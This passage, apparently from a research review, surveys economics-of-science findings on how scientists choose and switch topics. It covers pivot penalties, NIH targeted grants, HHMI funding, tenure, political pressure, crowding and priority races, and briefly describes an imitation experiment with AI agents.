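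Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots tend to be novel, in that they cite unusual combinations of journals. Highly cited papers typically combine a few unusual pairings with mostly conventional sources, but papers with large pivots tend to lack the conventional part. Even among papers similar in both respects, those with larger pivots did substantially worse. Perhaps specialists have a better idea of which unusual combinations are worth trying, or their colleagues are more likely to notice the result.

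Large pivots don't seem to improve the odds of extraordinary success, either. The tenth of papers with the smallest pivots were three to seven times as likely as the tenth with the largest to be among the most cited, at every threshold the researchers tried from the top 10% to the top 0.1%.

Wang and colleagues found that recognition for novel work often comes late, which could make pivots look worse than they are. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the paper, raised the timing of rewards as an alternative explanation for the penalty. The reviewer also questioned measuring pivots by journal instead of field. The published version addresses much of this, because the penalty was similar whether the researchers counted citations for two, five or ten years, and it also appeared when they used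 fields. The reviewer also complained that the paper says too little about the benefits of pivoting, which is harder to answer because citations to a newcomer's own papers don't show how much her new colleagues learned from her.

### The rewards of focus

Scientists who concentrate on a few topics also seem to get more citations. De Rassenfosse, Higham and Penner (2022), in *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, measured how narrowly each of 29,197 biomedical researchers focused in successive three-year periods. When a researcher was one standard deviation more specialized, each of her papers received about 25% more citations. The gain could exceed 70% early in a career, possibly because a newcomer can become known more quickly in a small community. It shrank later but lasted throughout the 35 years they observed.

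All of these researchers had published at least 100 papers, so the results leave out people who specialized in an unproductive topic. The figures may therefore make early specialization look safer than it is.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues also found that researchers who changed topics more from one three-year period to the next had more citations per paper in the later period. They suggest that sudden changes hurt in the short run, but some change over the longer run helps.

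This is plausible given how Hill and colleagues measured pivots. If an immunologist starts studying memory, her first paper on it counts as a large pivot because everything she wrote in the previous three years was about immunology. Her tenth counts as a small one because most of her recent work is by then about memory. If the first paper fails and the tenth is a hit, the failure counts against large pivots and the hit counts in favour of small ones, even though she would never have written the hit without changing topics. The pivot penalty thus mostly reflects how much worse the first papers in a new area do, and can't show whether the whole move was worthwhile.

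In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) studied the careers of 20,040 scientists. They found that scientists often explore and then focus around the start of a hot streak, a run of unusually influential work. A hot streak was 19.2% more likely than usual to begin when a scientist went from exploring varied topics to concentrating. It was less likely than usual to begin after exploration that didn't lead to focus, or at the start of a focused period that didn't follow exploration. John Fenn, for example, worked on many topics before he concentrated on electrospray ionization, which turns large molecules into charged particles so that chemists can weigh them. He won a Nobel Prize for it in 2002.

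This is not a recipe for a hot streak, because finding an excellent problem may cause both the focus and the streak. Scientists naturally stop looking once they happen on an excellent problem, and they have no reason to focus if they find nothing good. Fenn's career also gives little guidance on how long to explore, because the hard part is recognising a problem worth settling on.

### Changing discipline before a career begins

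People applying for a doctorate have much less to lose by changing fields than established scientists, who leave behind a reputation and a network as well as knowledge. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American public university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree.

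After adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences, the average change of subject was associated with a 0.80 percentage point lower chance of admission. That is a relative difference of 5.3%, given the university's overall acceptance rate of 15.0%. The average change was fairly modest, about as large as moving from physics to astronomy. The penalty seemed to be about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone in the new field, though this estimate is imprecise.

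Among students who enrolled, an average-sized change of subject was associated with a 10.7% lower graduation rate at any given time. Those who changed subject had no clear advantage in publications or citations and were no more likely to be among the most cited in their year. The penalties appear before students have much reputation to lose, so loss of reputation can't fully explain them. Gaps in students' knowledge of the new subject are a likely cause of slower graduation, and admissions committees may doubt outsiders' commitment.

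Xiang and colleagues do not claim that changing discipline causes students to graduate more slowly. Students who strongly prefer novelty may be more likely both to change discipline and to leave before finishing. The data also come from one university and include only the outsiders it admitted. If its admissions committees are good at choosing outsiders who will succeed, the average outsider would do worse than these results suggest.

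A field may still gain from newcomers even if switching hurts them. Xiang and colleagues give the example of physicists who brought quantitative methods to biology and helped launch molecular biology.

### Whether the penalty keeps scientists in place

A penalty for changing topics doesn't prove that scientists stay with a topic because they fear the penalty. An immunologist who lacks the skills to study memory would probably do badly if she tried, and the same lack of skills may keep her from ever considering it. Others stay because they like their topic or because their grant covers nothing else. In the beach model, large changes are rare even though the model doesn't include fear of a penalty.

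Some of the evidence counts against fear of the pivot penalty as the main reason scientists stay with a topic. More than a third of the doctoral applicants tried to change subject despite having worse odds. Physicists switched topics more often over the twentieth century, and Hill and colleagues found that the pivot penalty grew in 88% of fields between 1970 and 2019. If fear were the main reason, switching should have become rarer. But applicants may not know the odds, and many of the physicists were alternating between topics they already knew, which would usually count as small pivots.

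Staying can also be good judgement when a scientist's present problem is much more doable for her than the alternative. How much money it takes to make her switch would be better evidence of how she weighs the drawbacks of moving than the citations she gets afterwards.

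## How grants and job security change what scientists study

When a government spends more on a topic, the number of papers about it can rise without any scientist choosing a different problem. Suppose the NIH spends more on opioid addiction, and 100 more papers a year appear about it. Forty might come from scientists who had always studied addiction but would have left research without the money. Another 35 might come from scientists who switched from other subjects, and the remaining 25 from scientists who kept doing the same experiments but added the word "opioid" to their abstracts.

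Money can affect who does research, what they study, or how they describe their work. Only the 35 papers by scientists who moved show a change in problem choice, but counting papers can't distinguish them from the rest.

### How much money it takes to change direction

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much funding scientists need before they will change direction. Myers used the NIH's targeted grants, for which the agency names a topic and invites proposals on it, whereas in most NIH competitions scientists propose their own topics. A targeted call sets aside roughly $2–3 million for a fairly narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children (Myers, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*).

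NIH staff told Myers that the agency's targeted calls for research have both political and scientific origins. Members of Congress ask for research on particular diseases, and staff look for gaps in what the agency already funds. The two often mix. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for defences against a range of pathogens. According to Myers's online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Thomas Insel, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said that his institute used such calls partly to open up neglected fields. Targeted calls are therefore often for work that few scientists were already proposing.

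Myers first measured how close each call was to each scientist's earlier publications, with a formula that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles:

similarity(a, b) = sum over all topics j of w(j, a) × w(j, b), with w(j, a) = λ(j, a) / √f(j).

Here f(j) is how common topic j is across the whole literature, and λ(j, a) grows with how often document a mentions that topic. If two topics come up equally often in both documents but one is a hundred times rarer in the literature, the rarer one adds a hundred times as much to the score. A shared mention of an obscure virus therefore raises the score much more than a shared mention of mice, which barely raises it.

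He then looked at who applied. Pairing every potential applicant with every call gave him 20.2 million pairs, and scientists applied in about one of every 1,800. In simplified form, his model is

chance of applying = F(similarity) + G(money available) + δ × (expected number of rivals) + other features of the call.

Myers predicted how many rivals each scientist would expect, based on how closely other people's work matched the call. Using the actual number would make it look as if scientists enjoyed competition, because a call that is attractive for reasons the data don't capture will draw many applicants.

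The model estimates how much extra money would offset a change in direction by comparing how money and similarity affect a scientist's chance of applying. Suppose, using invented figures, that an extra $1 million raises that chance by one in 10,000, and a certain loss of similarity lowers it by four in 10,000. The scientist would then need an extra $4 million to make up for that loss.

Similarity had three to six times as large an effect on applications as money did, in versions of the model that measure both in standard deviations and allow for competition. Applicants came overwhelmingly from the scientists who were already closest to a call. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

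Myers estimates that a scientist would want about $4 million in expected funding, meaning the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, to change direction by 30%. According to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a change of one standard deviation requires four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

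A change of this size is small. Suppose a virologist has just tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. Staying with the same species, she could next test a dengue vaccine or a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, which is a little further from her Zika work. By Myers's estimate, she would choose the immunodeficiency project over the dengue project only if its expected funding were about four times as large.

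### What the price includes

Myers's $4 million estimate combines the virologist's cost of switching topics, such as retraining and buying equipment, with her lower chance of winning a grant on a topic she knows little about. The model also assumes that scientists see every call. If the virologist never heard about a call on bone disease, the model would count her failure to apply as reluctance to study bones.

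Scientists also commonly make changes of this size without a premium when they choose the topics of their proposals themselves. So the high price may be mostly for moving in a direction someone else has picked. A virologist who chooses her own next virus can wait for one that suits her methods and collaborators, but when she responds to a funding call, the funder has already chosen the virus.

### What winners do with the money

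Myers tested whether targeted grants change research by comparing winners with losers whose proposals had received the same score. The NIH's institutes have separate budgets, so one proposal can be funded while another with the same score is not, if the first went to an institute with more money that year.

Grant winners published more than losing applicants, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years. In *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary of the working paper, Dinerstein (2019) reports that these grants typically lasted four years and that many winners returned to their main interests when the money ended.

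Myers found that targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than cover the additional cost of steering research. So a funder could get good value from a call even if it changed nobody's interests, because it would have attracted capable people already close to the topic.

### Changing the description instead of the work

Part of the shift that Myers measured could be a change in wording. His similarity score depends on the terms that scientists use, and rare terms count heavily. If a biologist who studies a brain receptor wins a grant on opioids, she might mention opioids in her abstracts for four years and then stop. Her papers would seem to move toward the topic and back, even if her experiments stayed the same. Such relabelling may also explain some of the growth in oncogene projects.

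Scientists can also keep a change of direction out of their proposals. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes the case of Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah. In 1980 he asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier research but thought the third, a way to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." The work won him a share of a 2007 Nobel Prize.

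Capecchi expected to lose his funding if the project failed. It is safer to seek a grant for work that is nearly finished. Azoulay and colleagues write that NIH reviewers ask for so much preliminary evidence that many applicants propose research that is already well developed. A scientist who does this can use the grant to start a new project, then use the early results to support her next application. Her proposals would be a poor guide to the research her grants funded.

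Junior researchers may have less room for this. In *Maintaining the Heterogeneity in the Organization of Software Engineering Research*, Yue, Jiang and Wang (2026) complain that many new faculty members have to fit their topics to funders' priorities instead of their own interests or expertise. This is an opinion essay about one field, and they don't say how often these researchers change their experiments and how often they change only their wording.

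### Funding people instead of projects

Azoulay and colleagues examined whether scientists explore more when their funder tolerates failure. They studied 73 biologists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, appointed as investigators from 1993 to 1995. HHMI usually appointed people for five years and let them change projects whenever they liked. Its first review was lenient, and investigators who lost the appointment received money for two more years. The standard NIH grant paid for a specific project and typically ran for three to five years. NIH reviewers were also much less forgiving of failure.

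HHMI picks exceptional scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues needed an exceptional comparison group. They chose 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields, most of whom would still have depended on the NIH. They then estimated each person's chance p of an HHMI appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, career age and other characteristics, and gave each prize winner a weight proportional to

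p / (1 − p).

A prize winner with a 50% chance thus counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance (1 compared with 0.11). This weighting makes the comparison group resemble the HHMI investigators. Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that lasting differences between people would cancel out.

HHMI investigators' output of papers rose by 39% relative to the comparison group. Their output of papers among the most cited 5% rose by 55%, and among the most cited 1% by 97%. The groups didn't begin to diverge until four or five years after the appointments, so a funder that judged the investigators after three years would have seen no benefit.

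The investigators also changed what they studied. Azoulay and colleagues compared the subject keywords on each scientist's papers before and after the appointments and found about 10% less overlap among HHMI investigators than among prize winners. Keyword overlap is more direct evidence about problem choice than citations are, but the effect is much smaller.

Matching can't rule out that HHMI chose people who were about to branch out anyway, because it only balances characteristics that the researchers could observe. They also had no data on the scientists whom HHMI nearly appointed. HHMI investigators published 35% more "flops", papers that ranked lower for citations than anything they had written before. The researchers argue that this counts against the selection explanation, since a committee that simply picked future stars should have ended up with fewer flops. But the investigators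 also published more papers overall, so the share that flopped may not have risen.

HHMI investigators also had larger budgets, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The comparison therefore shows what happened when elite scientists received more money, time and freedom and better feedback together. It can't show how much any one of these would do by itself, or whether a typical scientist would respond the same way.

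### How reviewers treat novel proposals

Scientists who want to explore may have trouble getting grants to do it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016) found that reviewers tended to give lower ratings to novel proposals, defined as those combining keywords that had not appeared together before. This result is reported here from a literature review in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025), which also describes similar findings. Ayoubi and colleagues found that scientists with more novel work got lower ratings in a Swiss funding programme, and Veugelers and colleagues found that applicants with a record of risky research did worse at the European Research Council.

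Lower ratings don't prove that reviewers are biased against novelty, because unfamiliar combinations may be less likely to work. Reviewers may also mark down ideas outside their own expertise because they misunderstand them. To tell good judgement from bias, funders would need to fund some of the rejected proposals and see how they turned out.

After HHMI investigators were appointed, their applications to the NIH received worse scores than those of the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that NIH reviewers discourage exploration, but they acknowledge that people with secure funding may put less effort into applying for more.

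Scientists who expect low scores for novel ideas have a reason not to propose them, which may explain some of the caution in published research. Partly to counter this, Insel's institute used targeted calls to set money aside for risky work that might do badly in ordinary review. But review doesn't seem to favour safe work everywhere. In a 2018 study described by Ke and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that Japanese projects with competitive funding were more novel on average than those funded from internal budgets. This advantage held only for high-status researchers, and among low-status researchers competitive funding was associated with less novelty.

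### What professors say they would do with a grant

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to separate the effects of a grant's size and length by asking 4,175 American professors about imaginary grants. Each professor read about a single grant that could pay for any research, with a randomly chosen value from $100,000 to $2 million and a length from two to ten years. They then picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

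Sixty-one percent would have used the money to expand ongoing projects, 53% to take on riskier projects, 36% to work faster, 33% to pursue projects less related to their current work and 17% to make their results more reliable.

The size and length of the grant made little difference. Doubling the money raised the share of scientists who would expand ongoing projects by about 1.8 percentage points. It also seemed to lower the share who would move in new directions by about 1.1 points, though that could be chance because Myers and Tham made many comparisons. They suggest that a new direction may require people who are hard to find, such as a postdoc with the right skills, so a small sum is enough to explore it and a larger one is hard to spend well.

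Longer grants made professors care less about speed, but on average had no clear effect on their willingness to take risks. The effect on risk-taking depended on tenure, a permanent academic post that a university can rarely take away. Doubling the length of a grant increased the willingness to take risks by about seven percentage points more among professors with tenure than among those without it. A professor who faces a tenure decision in three years gains little from a seven-year grant, because she still needs results before the decision.

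The professors didn't value longer grants much, either. They would have given up only about $50,000 for an extra year, and the grants averaged about $780,000. Myers and Tham conclude that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than it affects what the winners do.

HHMI gave elite scientists near tenure a package of benefits, while Myers and Tham varied only the size and length of grants for professors of every kind. That may explain why this result seems hard to reconcile with the large gains among HHMI investigators. The answers are also only predictions by the 3% of professors who completed the survey. Some may have chosen "riskier projects" because it sounds bold, but that wouldn't explain the differences between grants, because the researchers assigned the grants at random.

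Ke and colleagues describe European evidence that suggests a different effect of job security. Veugelers and colleagues found that young scientists who won European Research Council grants were more likely to do risky research afterwards than young applicants who lost, but they found no such effect among established winners. A prestigious grant may give a young scientist some of the security that tenure gives an older one. Or the council may have picked young applicants who were already more inclined to take risks.

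### Before and after tenure

If job security encourages exploration, scientists should change what they study once they have tenure. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines from five years before the tenure decision to five years after it.

Output rose steeply before tenure and typically peaked the year before it. Output then stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology, but fell in mathematics, economics, sociology, business and political science. The change came at the same point relative to tenure for people who got it six years after their doctorates and for those who waited fourteen, so age alone can't explain it.

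In the five years after tenure, about two thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic, about a third dropped at least one, and almost all continued with at least one earlier topic. This resembles the gradual replacement of problems that Gieryn described. In the laboratory sciences, output on old topics fell after tenure, but papers on new topics made up for the decline.

Papers also became more novel after tenure, as measured by unusual combinations of cited journals, and fewer of them were hits. Both changes are consistent with secure professors taking more risks. But novelty rose without a sharp break at tenure, so the evidence that tenure caused the rise is much weaker than the evidence on output. The two-thirds figure also has no comparison with people who never got tenure, and active scientists may pick up new topics in any five-year period.

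Another possible explanation for the fall in hits is luck. Universities give tenure partly for successful papers, so any group of newly tenured professors will include some who were lucky. On average their luck won't last, so their hit rate will fall even if they work exactly as before.

After tenure, papers on new topics were more likely to be hits than papers that continued old ones. This seems to conflict with the pivot penalty, but Tripodi and colleagues counted a new topic only if it produced at least two connected papers. If a professor published one unsuccessful paper in a new area and gave up, that paper wouldn't count. The study therefore compared old topics with new topics that went well enough to continue.

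Job security can also help scientists stay with their current topics and ignore fashionable ones, as well as take up risky ones. Among the high-energy physicists Gautheron studied, those with more stable institutional positions changed their research interests less.

### Political pressure

Governments can also push scientists away from certain work. In recent years the US Department of Justice's China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, brought scrutiny to scientists with Chinese connections. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics.

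One study compared 6,926 US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. The two groups looked alike until 2019. After that, those with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others and moved further from their earlier topics. They were also more likely to stop publishing. By the end of 2021, 92% were still active, compared with 95% of the other group.

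These scientists were changing topics even before they received any new grants, so they weren't simply following new money. They may have been trying to avoid suspicion, or expecting that their old topics would no longer attract funding. Some of the shift could also come simply from losing collaborators. Li and colleagues measured it by the journals that scientists cited, and a physicist who stops working with a colleague in Beijing will probably cite different journals without that colleague's expertise.

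Among scientists who kept their topics, those with Chinese co-authors did worse in federal funding than the other group, but they had no clear disadvantage among scientists who changed topics. However, changing topics did not clearly protect scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. In the most politically sensitive fields, such as nanotechnology, it was associated with even larger losses. It is hard to say how much switching helps, because the scientists who benefited also had less to fear or more experience.

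### How far a funder can move a topic

Judging by Myers's estimates, $3 million isn't enough to persuade most scientists to make even a modest change in what they study, let alone turn virologists into bone specialists. Those who do change mostly return to their earlier topics within about five years. But a call for proposals can succeed if a handful of scientists already work on similar problems, and the NIH had about 140,000 potential applicants to choose from. Scientists' reluctance to switch matters most for truly neglected problems, where nobody does similar work.

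If scientists keep to their subjects mainly because switching is difficult, the obvious remedy is to fund the switch itself. Myers knows of no grant that does this. Funders almost always expect new results, which makes it risky for a laboratory to spend two years learning a subject.

The effects of a grant may last longer in the people trained on it than in the scientists who win it. Myers followed the applicants, most of whom already had interests to return to, but a doctoral student whom a winner hires to work on opioids has no earlier topic. If she comes to love the subject, as several of the engineering students did with projects they had taken for the funding, she may still be studying it long after her adviser has stopped.

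## Crowding on popular topics and races for priority

A topic that attracts new funding and keeps the students who trained on it can end up with many scientists. That may be fine, since an important topic should have more people than a minor one. A topic is crowded when moving some of its scientists to other problems would produce more knowledge overall. This can happen even if everyone knows what each problem is worth and chooses sensibly.

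### Ten scientists and two problems

Suppose ten scientists each choose between problem A, worth 100, and problem B, worth 50. Each has a 0.3 chance of solving the problem she picks, whatever the others do. Solving a problem twice is worth no more than solving it once, and everyone working on a problem can expect an equal share of the credit.

If n scientists work on A, they all fail with probability 0.7ⁿ, so each can expect credit of

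100 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ) / n.

With eight scientists on A, this comes to 11.8 each, while the two on B can expect 12.8 each. This split is stable because nobody gains by moving. A scientist who left A would be one of three on B and expect 11.0, and one who left B would be one of nine on A and expect 10.7. The total expected value is about 119.7.

Having six scientists work on A and four on B would be better, with a total expected value of about 126.2. But each scientist on B could then expect only 9.5, while one who switched to A could expect 13.1, so scientists would drift back toward eight on A and two on B.

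A scientist's share of the credit differs from what she adds to the total. The eighth scientist on A makes a difference only if the other seven fail and she succeeds, so she adds 100 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3, or about 2.5. She still expects 11.8 in credit, most of which her colleagues would have received without her. If she moved to B, she would add 7.4 there, so the total would rise by 4.9, but her expected credit would fall by 0.8.

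The loss from crowding is only about 5% in this example. If all ten scientists had chosen the more valuable problem, the total would have been 97.2, so competition for credit produces most of the needed spread across problems.

### Why ambition can help

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, made this point with a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them, and they never find the answer because only guesswork would have worked. In a neighbouring country, the chemists want only the prize, so some take up model-building because they would have fewer rivals. Kitcher's chemists choose between methods for one problem, but the same reasoning applies to a choice between problems.

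In his account, a prize-seeker leaves method 1, which has n users, for method 2, which has m users, if

p₂(m + 1) / (m + 1) > p₁(n) / n,

where p is the chance that a method succeeds with that many people. Suppose there are 30 chemists. X-rays have at most a 60% chance of success and models at most 30%, and either method gets close to its limit with ten people. Using one of Kitcher's formulas for p, prize-seekers settle at about 20 on X-rays and ten on models. The chance that one of the methods works is then about 90%, compared with 60% if everyone uses X-rays. The best split, about 16 to 14, is barely better.

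Ambition works less well when a method needs many people before it has a chance. Nobody wants to be the first to leave X-rays for model-building if one person working alone would achieve nothing. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory heads can help, because they can move a whole group at once. Stubborn people can help too. Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that it was impossible. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology even if it was irrational of du Toit.

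The chemists in his model know each method's chances of success, which real scientists rarely do. The University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative by two critics of the model, Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg. In their version, scientists explore an unknown landscape of research approaches and learn its shape as they go.

### Joining a race for a big problem

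Scientists can also stay out of a race and carry on with their ordinary work. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, included this option in a model where the first to solve a problem gets all the credit. A scientist i who joins can expect to gain

V × hᵢ/H − x × hᵢ × d/H − F.

V is the credit for winning, and hᵢ is her scientific capital, which includes her ability, equipment and staff. H is the total capital of everyone in the race, so hᵢ/H is her chance of winning. The problem's difficulty is d, and d/H is the expected time until someone solves it. The ordinary work she gives up is worth x per unit of capital and time, and F is the cost of getting started.

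In their example, Alice and Bob could try to decode some ancient symbols. Alice has a capital of 10 and Bob has 5, with V = 20, d = 5, x = 1 and F = 4. If Alice works alone, she expects to gain 11. If Bob joins, he expects to gain 1 and her expected gain falls to 6. Their combined expected gain is therefore 4 lower, which equals Bob's start-up cost, but the expected time to a solution falls by a third.

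Whether Bob should join depends on how much that time is worth to everyone else. But he considers only his own gain of 1, and ignores Alice's loss and the benefit of an earlier answer to other people. Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) therefore conclude in *Why scientists chase big problems*, slides on the same model, that a race can attract too many scientists or too few.

The model assumes that a second team with the same capital as the first doubles the speed, which is rather favorable to crowding. The two teams then finish in half the time, so together they give up no more ordinary work than one team would. If both teams have to go through the same slow steps, the second increases the speed much less.

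Bergstrom and colleagues also expect the scientists with the most capital to join the race and the rest to stay out. That could hurt research on less famous problems, since the scientists who join would often have done the best work on them.

Sharing early results can change who takes part in a race. In an example from the slides, two teams look for the cause of a fishery's collapse and then for a remedy. If they can publish the cause by itself, the weaker team drops out afterwards, but if they can publish only the full solution, both stay to the end and find it sooner on average. Sharing can therefore slow a discovery, although in another example from the slides it brings an extra team into the race.

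### Whether scientists follow large topics

These models show what could happen. To see whether scientists really do favour popular topics, Li, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly*, counted how many new papers appeared on topics of different sizes. They measured size by the number of earlier papers, so a large topic need not be a hot one, meaning one that is growing quickly. They then estimated α in

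new papers per topic ∝ (size of topic)^α.

If α is 0, large and small topics attract equally many new papers. If it is 1, a topic ten times as large attracts ten times as many. Their estimates of α imply the following figures for a topic ten times as large as another:

| Field | New papers in top journals | New papers in other journals |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 3.9 times as many | 5.4 times as many |
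| Mathematics | 4.8 times as many | 8.3 times as many |
| Economics | 3.3 times as many | 4.4 times as many |
| Biomedicine | 2.1 times as many | 2.8 times as many |

Li and colleagues conclude that scientists in all four fields follow large topics. They were surprised by the result for mathematics, because mathematicians often say they follow their own interests.

These estimates don't show that scientists flock to large topics from elsewhere. If nobody ever changed topic and everyone published at a steady rate, large topics would still produce the most new papers, because most people would already be working on them. In that case α would be about 1, which is higher than any of the estimates. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that large topics may be the most valuable ones, and that they have no good measure of value to check this.

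### Hasty work on promising proteins

Structural biology offers better evidence, because its problems are easy to compare. Scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which also records how well each shape fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as which species a protein came from and how many papers already mentioned it, to predict how many citations each structure would attract. They compared promising structures (at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (at the 10th).

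About 6% of unpromising structures were in a race, meaning that two teams independently finished the same structure before either made it public. The share was 3.8 percentage points higher for promising structures. Scientists also finished them about two and a half months faster, and the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Adjusting for protein size, in case promising proteins were harder to work on, hardly changed the result. The same laboratory head also tended to produce lower-quality structures when the protein was more promising. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, which governments fund to cover a wide range of proteins and which care less about publishing first. Quality fell with promise in these groups too, but less steeply. The difference suggests that competition accounts for a drop in quality of about 0.4 standard deviations.

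They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those who imagined a project good enough for a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% for a more modest project. Those who imagined a likely rival said they would finish in 11 months instead of 17 and run slightly fewer checks. A larger survey, with 8,237 responses, found similar haste across several fields. But a project's promise had the largest effect on expected competition in structural biology, perhaps because everyone there can see the same list of unsolved proteins.

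This evidence shows that promising problems attract more rivals and more rushed work, but not that they attract too many scientists. It may be worthwhile for several teams to study the same promising protein.

### What it costs to be second

The incentive to hurry depends on how much a scientist loses by coming second. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein identified 1,611 races, involving about 5% of projects in the archive. Losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones, or 44% of the pair's total, whereas Bergstrom and colleagues assume that losers get nothing.

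Structural biologists expect being scooped to be more likely and more damaging than it is. In a survey, 822 of them guessed on average that they had a 27% chance of being beaten to publication after submitting a paper, when the actual chance was about 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

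This mistake could reduce crowding, because scientists who fear losing nearly everything have a reason to avoid problems with many rivals. It could also give those who join anyway more reason to rush. Inexperienced scientists may be right to worry more than veterans. After losing a race, they received 34% fewer citations to their later work, compared with 16% fewer for veterans.

The 21% figure covers only teams that had already deposited their structures when a rival's came out. It leaves out scientists who gave up earlier and may have lost a year's work without publishing anything.

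### Why scientists end up on the same topic

Competition for credit explains why scientists might stay on a crowded topic, but they could have gathered there for several reasons, including shared evidence that the topic was promising. Kitcher's X-ray users all made the same choice because they judged the methods in the same way, and they would have done so even if they had never heard of each other. The coronavirus spike protein was likewise an obvious target in early 2020 to anyone following the news.

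Scientists can imitate only the choices they know about. Suppose Dora slightly prefers problem B but sees three people working on A and assumes they know something she doesn't. She joins them, and the next scientist sees four people on A. He may take this as four independent opinions that A is better, even though Dora preferred B.

Scientists may also crowd into a topic to get citations, even if they think another topic is more valuable. In Kitcher's model, each extra rival makes a method less attractive. But scientists who later work on a topic are also the ones who will cite papers about it, so a topic can become more attractive as it grows.

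*A theory of citations* (Olszewski, 2018) gives an example in which two thirds of researchers would do their most valuable work on topic X and the rest on Y. Half of all researchers choose the topic where their work would be most valuable, and half choose the one where it would be cited most. As a result, 75% work on X. A paper on X then has three times as many potential citers, so a citation-seeker chooses Y only if her paper there would be more than three times as good. In the model, citation-seekers also move into a topic as soon as they expect a breakthrough, sometimes in larger numbers than when it arrives. A rush into a topic before any results appear therefore isn't proof of imitation. Olszewski did not measure how many researchers actually behave this way.

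Finally, a large grant programme can draw many scientists to a topic even if they neither copied each other nor thought it especially promising. But funders can also spread scientists out. Structural genomics groups, for example, were funded to work on little-studied proteins, and 3% of their structures were in races, compared with 8% of other scientists' structures.

The effect of an intervention depends on which of these causes is at work. Hiding other people's choices, for example, would prevent imitation but wouldn't change a shared grant programme. Publication counts like those of Li and colleagues can't separate the causes, because all four would make large topics attract more papers.

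### An experiment on imitation among AI agents

To isolate imitation, Chupilkin showed earlier choices to some AI agents and hid them from the rest. The agents chose fewer different papers to read when they could see those choices. In a further experiment with 200 agents, he showed randomly chosen papers as already having five selections. Later agents chose these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14% for the others. Because the added selections were unrelated to quality, this is clear evidence that the agents responded to popularity itself.

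The agents also agreed a good deal without seeing each other's choices. In the main experiment, the ranking of papers was nearly the same in both conditions, and every agent chose one particular paper. All the agents used the same language model, which probably made their judgements unusually similar.

The experiment tested imitation only in AI agents, so it can't show how much human scientists imitate each other. The agents could also pick as many papers as they liked, whereas a scientist who follows the crowd to a new problem may have to give up years of other work.

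### When crowding is worth the cost

The best argument for putting many teams on one problem is that they may solve it sooner. If the problem is to find the cause of a deadly epidemic, finding it even a few weeks sooner could justify a lot of duplicated work. Several teams are particularly useful if they try different methods. In the example with ten scientists, each has an independent chance of success. But if all eight scientists on A used the same method and it couldn't work, eight would be no more likely to succeed than one.

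Competition made scientists studying protein structures finish sooner, but partly by doing worse work. Structural genomics groups, which had less interest in racing, deposited their structures an average of 0.6 years after collecting the data, compared with 1.7 years for other scientists. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these groups mostly worked on simpler proteins and didn't write papers about them. Still, it suggests that scientists can release results quickly without a race.

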